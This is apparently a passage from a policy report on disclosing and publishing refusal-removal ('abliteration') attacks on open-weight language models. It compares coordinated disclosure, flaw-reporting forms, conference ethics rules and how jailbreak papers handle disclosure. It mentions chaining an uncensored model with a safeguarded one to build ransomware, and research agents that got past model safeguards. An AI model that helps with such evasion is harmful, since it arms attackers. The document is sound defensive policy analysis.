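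Even a weak stripped model can be harmful. Sokhansanj cites a research team that had an uncensored model write basic ransomware, then had a stronger model with its safeguards intact improve it. A criminal who works this way needs the stripped model only for the part the stronger one would refuse.

Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and fix their own flaws may still have an advantage over attackers who rely on open ones. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview, and Raschka estimates that the gap between closed and open models is closer to three months. A company that takes longer than that to install its security updates will benefit little from the head start.

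## What disclosure rules advise when a weakness cannot be patched

Computer security has a standard practice called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and waits an agreed time before publishing. This gives defenders a head start, but it depends on a fix reaching the people at risk, and nobody can send a fix to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

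### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws goes back about 30 years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The finder sends the software's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The maker confirms the problem and sends users a repair. The finder then publishes, and a public catalog lists the flaw so that users can check whether it affects them. A deadline keeps the maker from stalling, and if the maker denies the problem, the finder can go public anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to run such a process, and the European Union requires the same of software manufacturers.

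Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers at Google who found an attack on ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and published only after the usual 90 days. That arrangement suits a closed model. OpenAI ran every copy of ChatGPT, so any change it made during those 90 days protected all its users at once.

The disclosure process requires someone to notify, a fix, a way to deliver the fix, and a delay that leaves people safer when it ends than when it began.

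| | Bug in ordinary software | Jailbreak prompt for a closed model | Refusal removal from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to tell | The software's maker | The company that runs the model | Every developer of open models, including future ones |
| A repair | Usually a change to the code | Retraining or a new filter | Partial defenses, for new models only |
| A way to deliver it | An update | A change on the company's own servers | None for copies already downloaded |
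| What a delay achieves | Users can update before attackers learn of the bug | The company can act before attackers learn of the prompt | Released models stay as exposed as before |

Researchers can privately warn today's developers, but doing so is laborious and misses any company that releases its first open model later. Repair is harder still, since Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A developer can train its next model to resist abliteration, but the defenses published so far do little against fine-tuning.

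Fixes cannot be delivered to models already released, partly because developers no longer control the copies. People who run ordinary software usually want a fix because the flaw exposes them to attack, but someone who strips a model of its refusals wants the weakness and would reject a corrected version even if it arrived automatically.

A delay would probably have achieved little in 2024. If Arditi and colleagues had told only the developers on 27 April and waited 90 days, they would have published on 26 July. The first defense based on the refusal direction took nearly five months even though the method was public, so the developers would probably not have had a defense ready by then. A longer delay would have kept the method from outside researchers, who built several of the later defenses.

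As an exception, a short private warning could be worthwhile when a researcher knows that a model is about to be released, because the developer can still keep the weights private.

### Software, locks and model weights

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students rebuilt the model and published it. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while computer security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

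In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied that software is an unusually favorable case for disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads over the internet with little effort from users. They saw no reason to assume that AI research would have the same properties, and proposed asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

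Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A scientific idea helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and finished weights help people who could not afford to train a model. For refusal removal, this suggests that the modified model is the most important thing to withhold, followed by the code. Lermen and colleagues roughly followed this order in 2023. The growth in uploaders after the automated tool Heretic appeared is also consistent with this reasoning, since such a tool helps people who could not have worked out the edit themselves.

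Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, if it brings more people to work on the problem, and if a solution exists that is easy to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case from 2003 in which the solution was hard to spread. A researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

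Refusal removal is more like the locks than like software. In one way it is worse, because a building's owner wants the new locks, while someone removing a model's refusals does not want a fix. But knowledge of the attack helps the defense more than it does in some other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Building the defense ReFAT, by contrast, required knowing about the refusal direction, as the attack does.

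Stored copies are also a problem in cryptography, which Shevlane and Dafoe list among the more secretive fields. Someone who has saved encrypted messages still has them after everyone moves to a stronger cipher, so publishing a way to break the old cipher exposes those messages permanently. New messages are safe, much as a developer's next model might be. But people sending messages have good reason to adopt the stronger cipher, while people who want a model without refusals have no such reason to switch to the next model.

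Researchers often argue that their paper adds little to the existing literature, or that another group would have published the same result. In the most demanding part of their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Under this rule, Arditi and colleagues could not defend their paper by arguing that earlier papers had already shown how to undo refusal by fine-tuning. Their other argument, that people were already making and sharing uncensored models among themselves in 2023, can still count because it concerns what misusers had rather than what researchers had written. A new paper on abliteration would be harder to defend, because the tools misusers now have came out of published research.

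There are reasons not to let the framework settle the matter. It deliberately considers only the security benefits of publication and leaves out others, such as understanding how models work. Shevlane and Dafoe were also thinking of other dangers, such as faked voices on the telephone, where the weakness lies in human habits. They concluded tentatively that publication probably makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

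### Whether refusal removal counts as a flaw

Reporting a flaw first requires deciding what counts as one. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of a model's design. They want developers to state that intent and scope in the model card, a document that describes the model's uses and limits. The developer would judge each report against the card, and an independent panel would hear appeals.

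The scope section exists mainly to exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't solve within a year. In one sample statement, the developer says, in effect, that a model has no protections and that nobody should report prompts that get around them. The developer of an open-weight model could add a similar sentence about abliteration, which would put every report of it out of scope.

That sentence would be useful because companies that build on the model would know not to rely on its refusals, and officials reading the card would know that a high refusal rate applied only to the unmodified version. It would also relieve the developer of any duty to respond. An abliteration paper on such a model would only confirm what the developer had already disclosed in the card.

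The advice changes if the developer advertises refusals that survive tampering. A researcher who removed them would have found a clear violation of the card, and would need to send the developer samples, give it time to respond, and appeal to the panel if it rejected the result. This is close to Rando's test for whether an attack paper is worth writing. The panel's work would be easier than with a closed model because anyone can download the exact weights in dispute, whereas the developer of a closed model can change the system so that nobody can reproduce the problem.

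Cattell and colleagues also propose expanding a card's scope to include any use that becomes common enough, even if the developer never intended it. People have downloaded stripped models tens of millions of times, so a panel could reasonably rule that altering the weights is now a common use and that developers may not exclude it. Researchers would then have a right to be heard, but the developer would still have no fix.

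### Reporting a weakness that many models share

A coordinated report has to reach every affected developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that this is unlikely unless the finder contacts each developer personally. They saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Researchers had several times asked the team where to report a flaw that affected multiple companies, and often the only answer was to fill in several different forms.

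The forms range from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in the one from the research organization MITRE. Three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Four belong to AI developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and accept reports only about those companies' own systems. The survey includes no form from Meta or Alibaba, whose models were among those Arditi and colleagues had tested. Either company may still accept reports, because Longpre and colleagues chose prominent examples and did not attempt a full list. The other eight systems accept reports about anyone's models, and some are run by organizations with long experience coordinating repairs across many software companies.

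People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only two of the 12 forms include this question. It is probably the most important one on the form when the report concerns refusal removal, because a developer can reconsider a release while the method is still private, but can only plan for a model without refusals once hobbyists have turned the method into a tool.

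Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Someone reporting a flaw fills in one form with as few as six required answers, and the software can send it to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. An author with a new abliteration method could use it to warn many open-model developers in an afternoon. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread from one model to others through fine-tuning, which they leave for later work. A developer might therefore get the warning while the makers of many models derived from its model do not.

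A single report could also reach people other than developers. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, and a hosting site with advance notice of a new method could decide how to treat models made with it before any were uploaded. Companies that run open models for paying customers could also prepare by adding filters on their own servers. If developers tried to remove refusals from their own models before release, as Hadley proposes, many of these warnings would be unnecessary because the developers would already know about the weakness.

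### What publication guidance requires

Publication rules apply whether or not anyone can repair the model. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Researchers should report more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences early and praise staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should ask reviewers to consider consequences and set up a separate process for papers that carry particular risks.

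The Partnership on AI counts blog posts and open-source code as publication. Under its guidance, authors should therefore consider how a method could be misused before they post a preview, such as the one Arditi and colleagues posted in April 2024, rather than waiting until the conference submission.

An abliteration paper that followed the recommendations would state what it contributes, why anyone would want it, how people might misuse it and how much computing it took. Legislators could learn from a low computing figure how weak the safeguard is, but misusers could also learn how little computing they need to remove it. The guidance recommends reporting the figure without specifying who should see it.

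The Partnership on AI also holds that a larger contribution brings a larger responsibility to consider consequences. That works for most research, where a small advance does little good or harm. It works less well for refusal removal, where a small simplification could let many more people use the method, but a researcher following this rule could conclude that it needed little thought.

In 2020, NeurIPS, the conference where Arditi and colleagues published, required authors to write about the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist. The checklist covered reproducibility as well as societal impact and research ethics, so an author who took it seriously would still have to decide whether to release the code.

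### What security conferences require

Security conferences have gone further. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of them. All six could reject a paper over ethics, but only USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required an ethics section in every paper. Four called for coordinated disclosure where it applied, typically when authors had found a vulnerability. None required every paper to discuss dual use.

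Those disclosure rules would probably not apply to most abliteration papers, because an author who applies a known kind of edit to a new model can say that the vulnerability is old and there is nothing to disclose. The requirement to describe mitigations is harder to avoid. In 2026, USENIX Security required authors to list either their mitigations or the risks they had left unmitigated. A candid abliteration paper would have had to state that nobody could stop people from using the method on every affected model already in circulation.

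USENIX told researchers with accepted papers that the 2026 rules also required an analysis of everyone the work might affect, or a justification for taking another approach. For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for new or substantial risks. Abliteration is now an established kind of research, so a reviewer could accept the twentieth variation with little ethical analysis, or could treat its risk as substantial because it works on a far more capable model than the first one did.

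The 2027 rules are more useful on code. If authors withhold material from the public because of "adversarial risk", USENIX asks them to share it confidentially with reviewers if they can. Reviewers could then check an abliteration method without its code being made public. Their check would be limited, since they have a few weeks and other papers to read. Later researchers would still have only the paper.

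Conferences have limited control over disclosure because findings can become public before the paper is published. USENIX lets authors post a preprint or publicly disclose a vulnerability while the submission is under review. In 2024, the tutorial on abliteration appeared months before NeurIPS published the paper. By then, an objection from the conference could only have kept the paper out of its proceedings. Authors whose papers USENIX accepts in the first round for 2027 can ask it to delay publication until August, almost seven months after the final versions are due. That would be ample time to patch a web browser, but the weakness discussed here has no patch to wait for.

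### What authors do in practice

Several recent papers on jailbreak prompts include statements about disclosure, and these show which parts of the security tradition researchers have kept.

Before publishing *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), Polyakov and Kuznetsov of the security company Adversa AI told OpenAI about their attack and shared their prompts and results. They removed harmful details from the published examples but kept the structure of the attack, arguing that secrecy would give little protection because any user could write such a prompt. The warning still made sense because it gave OpenAI time to change its models, even if other people were likely to find the same attack.

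*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withheld the prompts that had worked but released the testing framework. It reports successful attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Owiredu-Ashley told none of the companies, reasoning that the weaknesses were of a well-known type. If the exact prompts were useful enough to attackers to justify withholding them, though, they would have been useful to the companies too, and sending them would have taken little effort.

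In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) released full transcripts of their attacks on open-weight models but withheld the successful attacks on commercial services so that people could not use them immediately. They also planned to coordinate with the providers.

| | Warned providers | Withheld | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Yes, before publication | Harmful examples and most of the models' answers | Structure of the attack, overall results |
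| Owiredu-Ashley | No | Successful prompts, two of the test goals | Testing framework, scores |
| Nellessen and Kachman | Planned to | Successful attacks on commercial services | Code, transcripts for open-weight models |

The policy that Nellessen and Kachman chose seems to protect companies that can repair their models more than those that can't. A good argument for it is that withholding an attack on a commercial service gives the company time to fix the weakness, while withholding one on an open model doesn't lead to a repair. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, without needing a clever prompt.

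That argument doesn't cover people who use an open model without controlling it. A company might run one as an assistant for its customers. A stranger talking to it can't edit the weights but can copy a prompt from a published transcript. The company could add a filter if somebody warned it, but nobody has a list of such companies, and the model's developer may not know who they are.

The two reasons for secrecy also conflict when a weakness cannot be patched. Authors who withhold an attack to gain time for a repair have less reason to do so if no repair is coming, but those who withhold it because of the harm it could do have more reason, since the harm can continue for as long as people keep the weights. MLCommons follows the second argument. The papers above mostly follow the first, perhaps because security researchers learned their habits on software that somebody could repair.

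Withholding another description of ordinary abliteration protects hardly anyone, because the method is already public. The choice of what to disclose matters a great deal, however, when a method defeats a tamper-resistant model. The model's developer would have no way to protect copies already released, so waiting the usual 90 days would leave them just as vulnerable. The researchers should therefore announce promptly that the defense has failed, even if they show the working attack only to reviewers.

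### Recognizing a danger without reducing it

Happe and Cito's survey is better evidence of what a field normally does than a few ethics statements, though it covers a neighboring field. They examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents able to break into computer systems, and recorded what each reported about ethics. A stranger could use such an agent, just as they could use a method for removing refusals.

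Of the 54 papers, 21 (39%) came with public source code. Another 6 withheld the full code but printed attack prompts, so half the papers released something an attacker could use directly. Only 4 said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons. The other 23 did not mention whether the code was available.

Papers that acknowledged the risk of misuse were no more likely to withhold their code or prompts. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 (70%) acknowledged that people might misuse the work, compared with 12 (44%) of the 27 that released neither. The difference is suggestive at most, because with so few papers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers who release code may expect criticism and discuss misuse to answer it. Others may have kept their code private for reasons unrelated to safety, and so had no reason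 to discuss misuse.

Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognized the risk of misuse, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access or advising defenders how to stop this kind of agent. Those 8 were split evenly between the 27 papers that released code or prompts and the 27 that did not. Papers that recognized the risk offered at least general security advice far more often than the rest (52% against 9%). Most of the 54 papers (91%) described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated system.

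Happe and Cito could count only the steps that papers reported, and some researchers may have taken others. They also left out benchmarks and general evaluations, where habits may differ. Still, nine of the papers got around a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. The one paper that found a new vulnerability in ordinary software did report it to the maker. Researchers in this field seem to treat a software bug as something to disclose, but a model's refusals as an obstacle to their experiments.

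The 2024 paper on the refusal direction, by Arditi and colleagues, compares fairly well with this record. It warned that the danger from its own work could grow as models improved, and only 2 of the 54 papers did the same. It offered no safeguard, but it is hard to say what it could have offered for models already in circulation.

Happe and Cito doubt that the conferences' new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger. They would rather ask, "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" Researchers publishing an abliteration paper often can't name any such steps for the models people already have, so they would have to explain why the remaining harm is worth accepting.
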